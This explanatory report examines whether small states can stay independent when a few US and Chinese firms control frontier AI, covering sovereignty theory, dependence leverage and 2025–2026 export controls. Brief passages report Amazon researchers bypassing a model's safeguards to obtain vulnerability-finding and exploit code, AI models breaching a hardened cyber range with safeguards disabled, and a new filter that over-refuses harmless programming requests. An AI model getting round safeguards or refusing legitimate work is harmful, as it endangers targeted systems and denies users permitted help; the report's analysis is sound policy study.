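# Small states and frontier AI: whether they can stay independent, and which non-proliferation or access-sharing arrangements might help

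## What independence means for a state that does not control frontier AI

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A few companies in the United States and China build these systems, and the two governments can decide which foreigners may use them. Every other state has to get the technology from abroad, use something weaker, or go without. Researchers and officials disagree about how this affects those states' independence and what would protect it. Some proposals rely on non-proliferation, which means keeping a dangerous technology from spreading to more states or groups. Others rely on access sharing, which gives states without frontier AI a share of its use, inputs or profits.

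The problem is hardest for small states. A small state is one whose population, economy and armed forces are too small for it to secure itself or shape international rules alone. Scholars disagree on the population threshold. Most put it at 10 or 15 million, some as high as 30 million. A middle power, such as Canada, Japan or France, has real economic or diplomatic weight but still cannot match the United States or China in AI. Most writing on AI and dependence concerns middle powers. *Capability club*, a February 2026 commentary from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, counts the EU, Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea as middle powers and urges them to pool their resources. Such advice is much less useful to a country with few resources to contribute.

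### Legal sovereignty and practical independence

Independence, in the sense that matters for this debate, is a state's practical ability to decide its own policy and refuse another's demands. Legal recognition is something else. The political scientist Stephen Krasner spent much of his career pulling the two apart. Krasner (2001), in *Rethinking the sovereign state model*, distinguished four things that people call sovereignty:

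- International legal sovereignty is recognition by other states.
- Vattelian sovereignty, which he named after an eighteenth-century Swiss jurist, is the absence of any outside authority over a state's domestic affairs.
- Domestic sovereignty is a government's authority, and its actual control, inside its territory.
- Interdependence sovereignty is its ability to control what crosses the border.

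A state can have one of these without the others. The Soviet Union's satellites in eastern Europe had international recognition, but Moscow interfered heavily in their domestic institutions. Taiwan is close to the reverse. At the time of Krasner's (2013) *Recognition: Organized Hypocrisy Once Again*, only about twenty members of the United Nations recognised it, yet it governed itself, traded with the whole world and received American military aid.

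Practical independence overlaps most with the Vattelian sense but is wider. A government can keep every formal power and still give in whenever a supplier's government makes a demand. Krasner distinguishes several ways states lose autonomy. In a contract, a ruler accepts limits on the state's freedom in return for something, and both sides expect to gain. In coercion, a stronger state makes a credible threat that leaves the weaker one worse off, whether or not it yields. In imposition, the weaker state is too weak to refuse. Conventions, such as human rights accords, are a milder form in which a ruler's promise does not depend on what others do. An AI supply deal can begin as a contract and turn into coercion without any change to its text. The buyer signs on terms it likes and rebuilds its offices around the service, then faces new terms once leaving has become too expensive.

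Krasner also argued that sovereignty never had a golden age, because every major peace treaty since 1648 breached the Westphalian model in some way. The fair comparison for a small state's dependence on frontier AI is therefore its existing dependence on foreign banks, fuel and protectors, rather than full independence, which it never had.

### Where the power in dependence comes from

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the basic argument in a 1945 book on national power and foreign trade. Both sides of a trading relationship gain from it, so both would lose by ending it, but rarely by the same amount. Suppose ending it would cost a small country 5% of its income and its large partner 0.1%. The partner can credibly threaten to stop trading, and the small country has reason to concede almost anything that costs it less than 5%.

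Liu and Yang (2025), in *International Power*, measured this. In their model, countries settle their import plans before any dispute arises and cannot quickly switch suppliers once one does. To find A's power over B, they take the share of B's imports in each sector that comes from A and subtract the share of A's imports that comes from B. They then average across sectors, giving more weight to those with a low trade elasticity, where buyers find it hard to switch to another country's goods. In one of their examples, China halted exports of critical minerals to Japan during a territorial dispute in 2010. Japan bought about 87% of its supply from China, which controlled 97% of world production, so it had almost no other suppliers to turn to.

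Across country pairs from 2001 to 2021, a rise of one standard deviation in this measure preceded a 38.4% increase in meetings, appeals, threats and other dealings between the two governments in the following year. Liu and Yang could not observe what would have happened without those dealings, so their result shows that lopsided dependence leads governments to deal with each other more, but not that the weaker side then gives in. They also found that governments take the danger seriously, because countries tended to cut their imports from a partner when a close election abroad soured relations with it.

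For AI, the strength of a threat to withdraw a frontier system depends mostly on the elasticity, meaning how easily the state could substitute another system. One possible substitute is an open-weight model, whose weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) anyone can download and run. The threat would be weak if such a model could replace the frontier system with little loss, but strong if the best systems do things that no substitute can.

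*Weaponized Interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) extends the discussion from Hirschman's pairs of countries to networks, many of which come to have a few hubs that everyone else must pass through. A state with legal authority over a hub can monitor the traffic through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or deny others use of the hub, which they call the chokepoint effect. Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as the ability to turn a position in a network into a bargaining advantage. The standard example is SWIFT, the messaging system banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the United States used SWIFT data to trace terrorist groups' funding, and in 2012, as Lawfare recounts, the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT into cutting off Iranian banks.

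Frontier AI exposes small states to both the chokepoint effect, in which another country can cut off their access, and the panopticon effect, in which it can see their information. The second deserves as much attention as the first. A small state may buy very little from the United States and still send its payments, files and chatbot queries through companies bound by American law. For example, a foreign ministry that drafts its negotiating position with a model running on foreign servers sends that position abroad.

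### Who holds frontier AI, and what a foreign government can cut off

Compute, meaning the specialised chips and data centres that train and run AI, is highly concentrated. In February 2026, ECFR put the United States and China's combined share of the world's supercomputing capacity at around 90%. The two countries released 73 cutting-edge models in 2024, while all other countries released 13. *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War* (Gupta, 2026) quotes a similar estimate from Sam Winter-Levy and Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, that the two countries have 90% of computing power, 70% of the top machine-learning researchers, and more than twice the AI investment of all other states combined. Even large states can depend on foreign compute. India's national AI programme has installed over 38,000 AI chips, all of them foreign, and Gupta reports that 90% of the country's AI compute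 runs on American servers.

The AI capabilities that a foreign government can take away from a state depend on how the state gets them. The most common arrangement is hosted access, in which users reach a model over the internet and the developer keeps the weights. The usual legal tool for cutting off supply is an export control, which bars suppliers from providing a good, technology or service to foreigners without a government licence.

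| Form of access | What a foreign government can cut off | What the state has left |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted access | The service itself, at once, or its quality by degrees | Its own data, and no model |
| A copy of the weights on compute rented from a foreign company | The rental | The copy, idle until other machines turn up |
| A copy of the weights on compute it owns | Newer models, replacement chips, repairs | A working system that ages |
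| A model it trained itself on compute it owns | Chips and repairs | A working system, and staff who can improve it |

The great attraction of model weights is that nobody can recall them once a state has downloaded them. The state can also alter the model. Gupta draws a comparison with the Rafale, a French fighter jet. India bought the aircraft, but France kept the source code for its radar and mission computer, so India needs French consent even to fit its own weapons. A customer with hosted access is in a similar position because it can change the model only on the developer's terms.

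A supplier can cut off hosted access gradually. Gupta describes a "soft kill switch", in which the supplier slows the responses, lets accuracy decline, or replaces the newest version with an older one, and the customer can hardly prove that anyone intended it. A state can remain dependent even with a data centre on its own soil, if a foreign company owns the centre and answers to a foreign government. The centre may also become a target. In the war between the United States and Iran that began in February 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates.

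### Four routes to lost independence

Withdrawing access to a model works mostly as a threat. A government moves a task such as tax audits or hospital scheduling onto a hosted model. Over a few years it lets the old software lapse and stops hiring people who could do the job without the model, so losing access would be more disruptive even though the contract hasn't changed. Then the supplier's government wants something, perhaps a vote at the United Nations or a ban on a Chinese contractor. The dependent government takes the risk of losing access into account whether or not anyone mentions it. If it gives way, nobody has to carry out the threat, and outsiders see only that it changed its mind, which makes this kind of pressure very hard to measure.

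The cut-off of June 2026 showed that access to frontier AI can be withdrawn, but an older case shows more clearly how withdrawal works. In 2022, according to Gupta, Ukrainian sea drones on their way to attack Russian warships in Crimea lost their connection and washed ashore. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX runs the Starlink satellite network, had decided not to activate the service there, and Ukraine had no authority to compel him. Nobody was demanding a concession, so this was dependence rather than coercion. A government can also have a service withheld. In 2026 the American firm Planet Labs withheld its satellite images of Iran and the surrounding war zone at the White House's request.

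A supplier's good intentions give a dependent state limited protection. In March 2026 the US Department of Defense declared Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, a supply-chain risk after the company tried to prevent Claude's use in mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued and won a preliminary injunction in one court, but another court declined to suspend the designation. A foreign defence ministry with a contract would not have had comparable standing in court.

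The second route is weaker defence, and there is now a direct test of cyber defence. On 1 December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests frontier models, published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network that it had hardened against attack. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Help Net Security, 2026) describes a network with separate domains for corporate, management and research systems, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and automated protection on its machines. Nobody had planted a way in. Each AI model started from an attacker's computer with a network connection but no login. Its only goal was to take administrative control of the research systems by recovering the scrambled form of one administrator's password.

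Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the simulation in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that went to completion. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish an easier, weakly defended network only in April, when it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI.

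Several test conditions favoured the attacker. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion, an important Windows protection for credentials was off, and a misconfigured router let the models reach internal services that should have been harder to access. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. He also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some share of British company networks unaided. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports his view that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. This second warning matters more for small states, because a ministry with no security staff on duty at night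 resembles the test fairly closely.

A state can lose independence by relying on others for its cyber defence. AI makes attacks easier to mount, and the NCSC now tells defenders to fix vulnerabilities within hours. Keeping that pace requires models about as good as the attacker's, and the developers choose who gets them. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was offering GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version with fewer restrictions, to vetted defenders. A state without such access has to ask for it or wait for an open-weight equivalent. Haigh, citing AISI, put that wait at four to six months, down from six to ten months in AISI's 2025 evaluations, and expected open models comparable to Astra during 2027. The shorter wait helps excluded defenders, but it also gives criminals the same tools sooner. A government that cannot defend itself in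 the meantime will look for a protector with better access, and will then have to take that protector's wishes into account.

Middle powers such as Britain are better placed. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* reports that AISI again has access to major American models before their release. That access depends on a testing body that few small states could staff. The same reasoning applies to military power, though the public evidence is thinner. Gupta calls the Iran war the first in which American forces used frontier AI at such scale, and forces without comparable tools, or with rented ones, will deter less. Whether such a lead could become a decisive strategic advantage, large enough to overpower all other states together, is a separate dispute.

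A state can also lose independence through its budget. If an accounting firm in a small country replaces twenty clerks with a subscription to a hosted model, money that was paid and taxed as wages in the country goes abroad, and the developer pays tax on its profit wherever it books it. The country may still become richer if the firm cuts its prices or wins foreign clients, but a treasury that relies on taxing wages collects less. To make up the shortfall, the state can tax the service, which the developer's home government may treat as a hostile act, or borrow from lenders, who attach conditions. Krasner's examples of breached autonomy include the bondholders' committees that regulated finance in some nineteenth-century Balkan states.

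Evidence that AI has already done this to any state is lacking. The nearest real case concerns tax and technology companies in general. RSIS's *The Strategic Use of Artificial Intelligence by Small States* (2025), a commentary from a school of international studies in Singapore, cites Ireland, which could not block the European Union's rulings against its tax arrangements with Apple. The outcome obliged Ireland to collect more revenue, but Ireland lost the final say over how to tax the foreign firms its economy had come to depend on.

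The last route is through rules set abroad. A developer decides what its model will refuse and which assumptions shape its answers, and those decisions apply to every user. The developer's home government may add conditions to the export licence. A state that wants to keep its supply then has reason to align its own laws on data, online speech or dealings with the supplier's rivals. ECFR writes that the United States used its technological dominance to demand trade and regulatory concessions from Britain, though this does not show that Britain made them. In October 2026 Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, called the matter one of democratic power, because if the state has no meaningful control over technologies that the country depends on, its voters have none either.

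The rules a state adopts under outside pressure may be good ones. After the First World War, the great powers made recognition of more than 25 new states conditional on protections for minorities, and by Krasner's account only Hungary and Czechoslovakia embraced them. Few people now would call minority rights a bad cause, but the other governments had not chosen these protections. A small state offered AI on condition that it adopts someone else's safety law would be in much the same position.

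### Three kinds of small state

These routes do not threaten all small states equally, because some of them hold something that the other side would miss.

Taiwan dominates the production of semiconductors, which AI developers cannot do without. Liu and Yang find that Taiwan has significant power over many countries, and that this power comes more from its dominance in semiconductors than from its overall size or total exports. Taiwan is only arguably a small state, since it has some 23 million people and few formal diplomatic relations, but it is the clearest example of a country that controls a chokepoint, a step in a supply chain that so few can perform that they can withhold it from others. If another country threatened to cut off Taiwan's access to AI, Taiwan could threaten to withhold chips in return. Using this leverage weakens it, however, because importers who come to distrust a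 supplier look for ways to depend on it less.

Singapore is a rich business hub with over 70 data centres and more than 25 undersea cables. Amazon's cloud division is investing another S$12 billion there by 2028, and American and Chinese firms work side by side. RSIS argues that the more deeply a small state embeds itself in the AI supply chain, the more a larger power would lose by coercing it. This argument is right but limited, because foreign companies own much of Singapore's equipment and the frontier models that run on it, and other cities can host data centres, whereas almost nobody else can make Taiwan's chips. Wealth does not put a state beyond pressure either, as Qatar was rich when its Arab neighbours blockaded it in 2017. But Singapore's money does buy alternatives, including several suppliers at once and a national AI strategy with more than S$1 billion of public funding.

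Most small states are more like Rwanda, which is neither a chokepoint nor a rich hub, than like Taiwan or Singapore. Rwanda has a vote in international bodies that count states equally, and it has allies of its own size. With Singapore, it launched an *AI Playbook for Small States*, a collection of strategies from members of the Forum of Small States. By Hirschman's reckoning, losing access to frontier AI would do Rwanda little harm as long as few of its offices use it. But Rwanda will still face cyberattacks and be affected by rules that others make, and each service it moves onto a foreign model to catch up with richer countries adds to what the supplier could threaten to take away.

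## How access was granted and withdrawn in 2025 and 2026

Between January 2025 and November 2026 the United States repeatedly changed the terms on which foreigners could buy advanced AI chips or use frontier models. Most of the changes came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that runs export controls. China proposed controls of its own in October 2026. This short record is nearly all the direct evidence on how suppliers of frontier AI treat the states that depend on them.

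### The chip quotas of January 2025

On 13 January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorted countries into three tiers. Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export* (2025) counts 18 allies that the rule exempted, including Britain, Japan and South Korea, and about 120 countries whose chip purchases it capped. The third tier consisted of Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo. It included China and Russia, but also Haiti, Eritrea and the Central African Republic, which were not generally regarded as rivals in AI.

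The cap was set in total processing performance (TPP), the combined computing power of all the chips that exporters could send to a country. Each country in the middle tier could have 790 million TPP, or roughly 50,000 high-end chips, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a summary by the law firm Perkins Coie. A country could double that if its government made certain commitments to Washington. The cap did not vary with a country's size, so India, which has 38,000 chips in its national programme alone, would soon have been constrained by it, while Rwanda would probably never have reached it.

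Data-centre operators could avoid the quota by getting approval from BIS in advance, because chips for approved operators did not count against the host country's allocation (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, 2025). Firms from any country outside the third tier could apply for national approval, but only firms from a list of favoured countries could get universal approval. A middle-tier country that wanted a lot of compute would therefore have had a strong reason to let American or allied companies own it. The rule also created a new control on the unpublished weights of certain advanced models.

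Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), by then under the Trump administration, announced that it would not enforce the rule. Its *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) cited the burden on American companies and the harm to relations with dozens of countries that the rule had downgraded "to second-tier status". Industry and American allies and partners were protesting at the time, so the downgraded countries may have had some influence on the decision. BIS promised a replacement but did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. Until then, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), companies could not be sure which parts of the rule still applied.

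In January 2026 BIS relaxed its policy on selling China the H200, an advanced chip from the American company Nvidia, from a presumption of refusal to case-by-case review. But on 31 May it reminded exporters, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that a Chinese-owned company needs a licence to buy controlled chips wherever in the world it operates. A Chinese company could still rent chips in Malaysia that it could not buy there, a gap that became important in November.

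### Mythos and its partner countries

The first large restriction on a frontier model came from its developer. In April 2026 Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. It offered the model to about 50 organisations through Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing such flaws before attackers could use them. By early June it had announced that it would extend the programme to about 150 more organisations in over fifteen countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reproduces a partial list of these countries from the Financial Times: Australia, Belgium, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland.

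The partners were organisations, not governments, so no foreign state acquired a right to the model. Most of them maintain software or infrastructure that people use far beyond the partner's home country, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic brings its most powerful Mythos AI model to India*. Choosing such partners is a sensible way to protect as many people as possible with a few hundred licences, but it favours countries that already have large technology firms. Of the countries on the partial list, only New Zealand and Switzerland have fewer than 10 million people, and both are rich. A poorer small state benefits when a foreign partner repairs software that its ministries use, but nobody in the programme has a particular reason to check the ministries' own systems.

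### The directive of 12 June 2026

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released a successor in two versions built on the same model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it. At 5:21 p.m. Washington time that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report, quotes the letter's requirement that Anthropic apply for a licence, "until further notice", before exporting or transferring either model to any destination in the world or to any "foreign person", wherever located.

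American export law defines a foreign person as anyone who is neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, or any company incorporated elsewhere. The order therefore covered a Canadian hospital, a French student in Boston and some of Anthropic's engineers. It took effect immediately. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. Its older models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

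Commerce used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it now needs a licence for something. The department does not have to publish the letter. S&P Global (2026) reports that the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, testified that the letter to Anthropic went through no interagency review and required none. An ordinary licence application goes before the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the law firm Greenberg Traurig called the letter the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

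The legal basis was weak. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Commerce cited a regulation on military intelligence in a short list of countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, and applied it to foreigners everywhere. It is also unclear whether a foreigner's use of a hosted model counts as an export, since the weights stay with the developer. BIS had treated cloud computing as a service outside its rules. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on its answers (distillation). But software makers face a similar risk when they sell programs abroad, and the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempts ordinary compiled programs. The diffusion rule included a classification that would have covered model weights directly, but the same administration had abandoned that rule a year before.

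None of this helped the users, because Anthropic complied before arguing. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later.

A report by Amazon researchers triggered the export controls. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could do the same. Kessler told Congress that the government based its decision on its own evaluation of the risks. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* also mentions a fear that a group linked to China might reach Mythos through the loophole, though only anonymous sources support this. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos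 AI models*, reports that some observers saw the decision as punishment, since President Trump had told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's models after a quarrel over military contracts.

None of these explanations involves pressure on a foreign government. Officials were worried about misuse and used export controls, which work by restricting foreigners. This is little reassurance to a small state, which can try to stay on good terms with Washington but can do little about a flaw that Amazon finds in Anthropic's product.

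### How the controls ended

Six days after the letter, four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, wrote to Lutnick. They asked what criteria would restore access, on what timeline, and who in the administration would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A foreign ministry had little hope of finding out if members of Congress had to ask.

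On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of named organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). Anthropic described the organisations as American. Commerce lifted the controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on 30 June, 18 days after the directive, and Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. When Anthropic announced that the controls had been lifted, it was still working with the government to restore its international partners' access to Mythos 5. The foreign organisations that had joined Glasswing in the spring therefore had to wait longer than some of the American ones.

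In return, Anthropic promised to give the government early access to its most capable models, report serious misuse, and set aside compute for official testing. It also trained a new filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but refuses harmless programming requests more often. Users in every country got that filter, although only one company and one government had negotiated it. The episode led to calls for other states to build a frontier model of their own.

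### Approval without an order

While Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small set of approved customers, after a request from the US government, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The government apparently did not require a licence this time. Under an executive order of 2 June, agencies were to set up a voluntary scheme in which developers could show the government a new model up to 30 days before release and work with officials to pick "trusted partners" for early access.

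In July CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the White House was deciding who could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI. According to the summary of the report in *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026), the government had to approve the partner lists for Glasswing and for Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme. The White House said participation was voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed. Kessler's testimony that month makes the sources easier to believe. When asked what would happen if the next developer did not come forward, he said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

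An informal arrangement like this is harder for a small state to deal with than a licensing rule, under which its government at least knows what it has to apply for. If a developer leaves a country's hospitals or electricity grid off a partner list, the country may never learn whether the developer or the White House made the choice.

### Britain's lost access and China's draft controls

Even a close ally of the United States can lose early access. Britain's AISI had spent weeks testing Fable 5's safeguards before the June launch, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The institute lost its early access to new American models in September and regained it in October. A country without a testing body would have had less to bargain with and might have waited longer.

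Chinese developers offer an alternative, and Axios noted in June that their open-weight models rivalled Claude Opus 4.8. But on 16 October China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne (2026), in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, reported that the draft would cover the deployment of restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of Chinese models through a website, an app or a programming interface. Technology already public through open-source releases or papers would be exempt, and further open-source exports would go through simplified licensing. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

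The Chinese draft restricts almost the opposite of what Washington restricted in June. The American directive stopped foreigners from using models whose weights never left the developer's control. Under the Chinese draft, a ministry abroad could go on sending queries to servers in China, but a Chinese company might need a licence to install a restricted model on the ministry's own computers. A state that cares about its independence would rather be able to install a model than use a hosted one, because nobody else can switch off a copy on its own machines.

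The draft does not settle how Beijing would treat future open-weight releases. A simplified licence could be a formality, or it could let officials hold back the best models while approving weaker ones. Neither outcome would affect weights that people have already downloaded. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, 2026) adds that exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until a final list takes effect, so the draft already affects them.

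### Singapore and the November chip rule

In December 2025 Singapore was among the first signatories of Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on securing the supply chains that AI depends on. On 16 November 2026 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule naming Singapore among five countries that would need licences for advanced chips, and put it into force three days later. The announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), uses "super intelligence" to mean AI.

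Anyone who sends advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, or moves them within those countries, now needs American permission. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) cited a "higher-than-normal" risk that buyers there would pass the chips on to China. *US tightens AI chip export rules to curb Chinas access* (News, 2026) describes a case in which American prosecutors alleged that smugglers had used hairdryers to move serial-number labels from real Nvidia servers to dummies, so that inspectors would not notice the originals were gone.

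The rule also closes the rental gap, and this part applies worldwide. An exporter needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that supplies more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China or another embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts this at about 750 of Nvidia's H100 chips, under 2% of the national quota in the old diffusion rule. The limit covers the combined total for linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting a Chinese customer's work among them. Data centres that already serve such customers on this scale have 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, which online shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people.

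Recipients with an American headquarters or parent company are exempt from the five-country requirement, provided the exporter reports the shipments, which it must do monthly according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026). Amazon can therefore fill a data centre in Singapore with chips without a licence under this requirement, but a Singaporean telecoms company has to apply for one. In CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*, Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, said the rule would hit anyone who wanted to own chips, including research institutes and national AI projects, while firms that rent from American cloud companies would be less affected.

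That is the feature of the rule that matters most for independence. The five countries can keep using AI, but they need American permission to own the machines that would make them harder to cut off. Renting from American companies may not be secure either, because President Trump has recently spoken about restricting the data centres those companies run abroad, though nobody yet knows what policy might follow.

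BIS decides licences case by case and considers how well a country's export controls work and how far it cooperates on enforcement, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Imposes New Restrictions on AI Chip Exports to Five Key Countries*. Indonesia has no dedicated export control law, and Thailand has not fully implemented its own. The licensing policy now gives both countries good reason to legislate in ways that Washington likes. Some experts in the region welcomed this, because better controls might attract investors.

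Singapore already had such laws. It had been investigating Megaspeed, the local cloud company at the centre of the smuggling suspicions, since February 2025, and learned only around June that BIS was interested too. Josephine Teo, the minister for digital development, said in CNA's *Singapore seeks to ensure 'trusted access' to AI infrastructure under US restrictions* that her government had asked for American help with the inquiry and had received very little information from the American server maker involved. After the rule came out, she promised to seek "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, and her government began talks with Washington.

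This case challenges RSIS's argument that a small state protects itself by embedding itself deeply in the AI supply chain. Singapore came under suspicion because so many chips and customers pass through it. Because the rule exempts American-owned companies, Washington could restrict Singapore's own buyers without much harm to the roughly 6,000 American firms there. The United Arab Emirates, another rich hub, also faces a licence requirement, with an exception for entities that Washington has approved in advance.

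Countries that make something the chip industry needs did better, though not all of them. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that the rule makes it harder to export advanced chips unless the company that designed them has a recognised status. Designers based in Taiwan can get "authorised" status, but those based in Israel cannot, and face immediate disruption unless BIS has already approved them individually. Israel designs excellent chips but, unlike Taiwan, does not control a chokepoint in the supply chain. Rwanda is not on the list of five, presumably because few chips go there, but A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) notes that the Commerce Secretary may add countries after consulting either the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

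The timing may have had little to do with the five countries. The Treasury and the National Security Council drafted the rule, and the Treasury Secretary had recently accused Lutnick of resisting tougher controls. President Trump was also about to meet Xi Jinping in China, and Josh Gilbert, an analyst at the trading platform eToro, told CNA that the rule could give Washington a new bargaining chip. If these circumstances explain the timing, Singapore's access depended partly on a dispute within the American government and on its negotiations with Beijing.

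### What the record shows

How much warning foreigners got depended mainly on the legal form of the decision.

| Measure | Form | Warning | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Published rule | 120 days | Abandoned two days before the deadline |
| Directive on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Private letter | None | Lifted after 18 days |
| China's draft controls, October 2026 | Published draft | Not yet final, but registration already required | Pending |
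| American chip rule, November 2026 | Published rule | 3 days, with 30 days for shipments in transit and 90 for existing data-centre customers | In force, with comments open until 19 January 2027 |

Hosted models are also faster to withdraw than chips. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 in an evening, but chips already running in Jakarta keep running when BIS stops the next shipment.

The official reasons for the restrictions were concerns about misuse and competition with China, not a wish to extract concessions from small states. The November change comes closest to an exception, because cooperation with BIS now counts towards a licence. Both of the American restrictions that ended did so because the US government changed its position, and American companies did much to persuade it. No foreign government had a formal say in either decision.

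The June shutdown is poor evidence of how much harm a long cut-off would do. Fable 5 was three days old and its predecessor was still running, so no tax office had yet rebuilt its work around the new model. Taiwan lost access on the same evening as Rwanda, but the shutdown lasted less than three weeks, so Taiwan had neither the time nor much reason to threaten anything in return. A single administration also made nearly all of the American decisions, so it is hard to tell lasting policy from the habits of a few officials. Most importantly, there is no recorded case of a supplier cutting off one small state in the middle of a dispute while continuing to serve its neighbours. That is the threat a small state has most reason to fear, and nobody yet knows whether a supplier would carry it out or how long the state could hold out.

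## The view that using AI well matters more than owning it

Many researchers think that states outside the United States and China would waste money by building their own frontier models in response to the June 2026 shutdown of Fable 5, because they cannot outcompete those two countries. They argue that a state gains most from AI by using it widely in its economy and government, and that the state can limit the risk of a cut-off by keeping several suppliers.

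*The Race Worth Winning* (Leicht and Ball, 2026) argues that using AI well matters more for middle powers than owning it. Anton Leicht is a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, and Dean Ball has advised the White House on AI. Middle powers do not control how companies build AI, but they do have working economies and bureaucracies that AI could improve. In their view, the race still open to these states is to adapt their institutions to frontier AI better than others do. Much of that work has little to do with models. For example, a land registry that uses AI to read a deed in seconds still takes months to transfer a house if three officials have to sign each file in turn.

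The paper, which the Foundation for American Innovation also published, leaves four questions open: how a state can secure lasting access to imported frontier AI, how it should reorganise its public sector, which bottleneck in the AI economy it could occupy to protect its revenue, and how it can support its citizens when income moves from wages to profits and from their country to the AI developers' countries. Access is the most serious question for a small state, because its gains from adopting AI depend on continued supply.

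*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a paper from the London think tank Chatham House, describes four ways to manage that dependence. A state can specialise in something the AI industry needs, as the Netherlands does with the machines that print advanced chips. It can align with one superpower, as the United Arab Emirates did when it offered capital and energy in return for American models and data centres. It can share the cost of infrastructure with other states. Or it can hedge by combining several countries' products, so that it can change supplier if one becomes unreliable.

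Hedging is closest to what Leicht and Ball have in mind. Japan, for example, relies on American cloud companies for computing power and frontier models but invests in Japanese-language models for government services. Chatham House advises hedging governments to buy systems that work with competitors' products, and to set aside money and agree terms with a replacement supplier in advance. Hedging takes skilled staff and may make American, Chinese and European suppliers suspicious. Chatham House therefore recommends it for states like Singapore and Japan, which have the resources for it and face no immediate threat to their existence.

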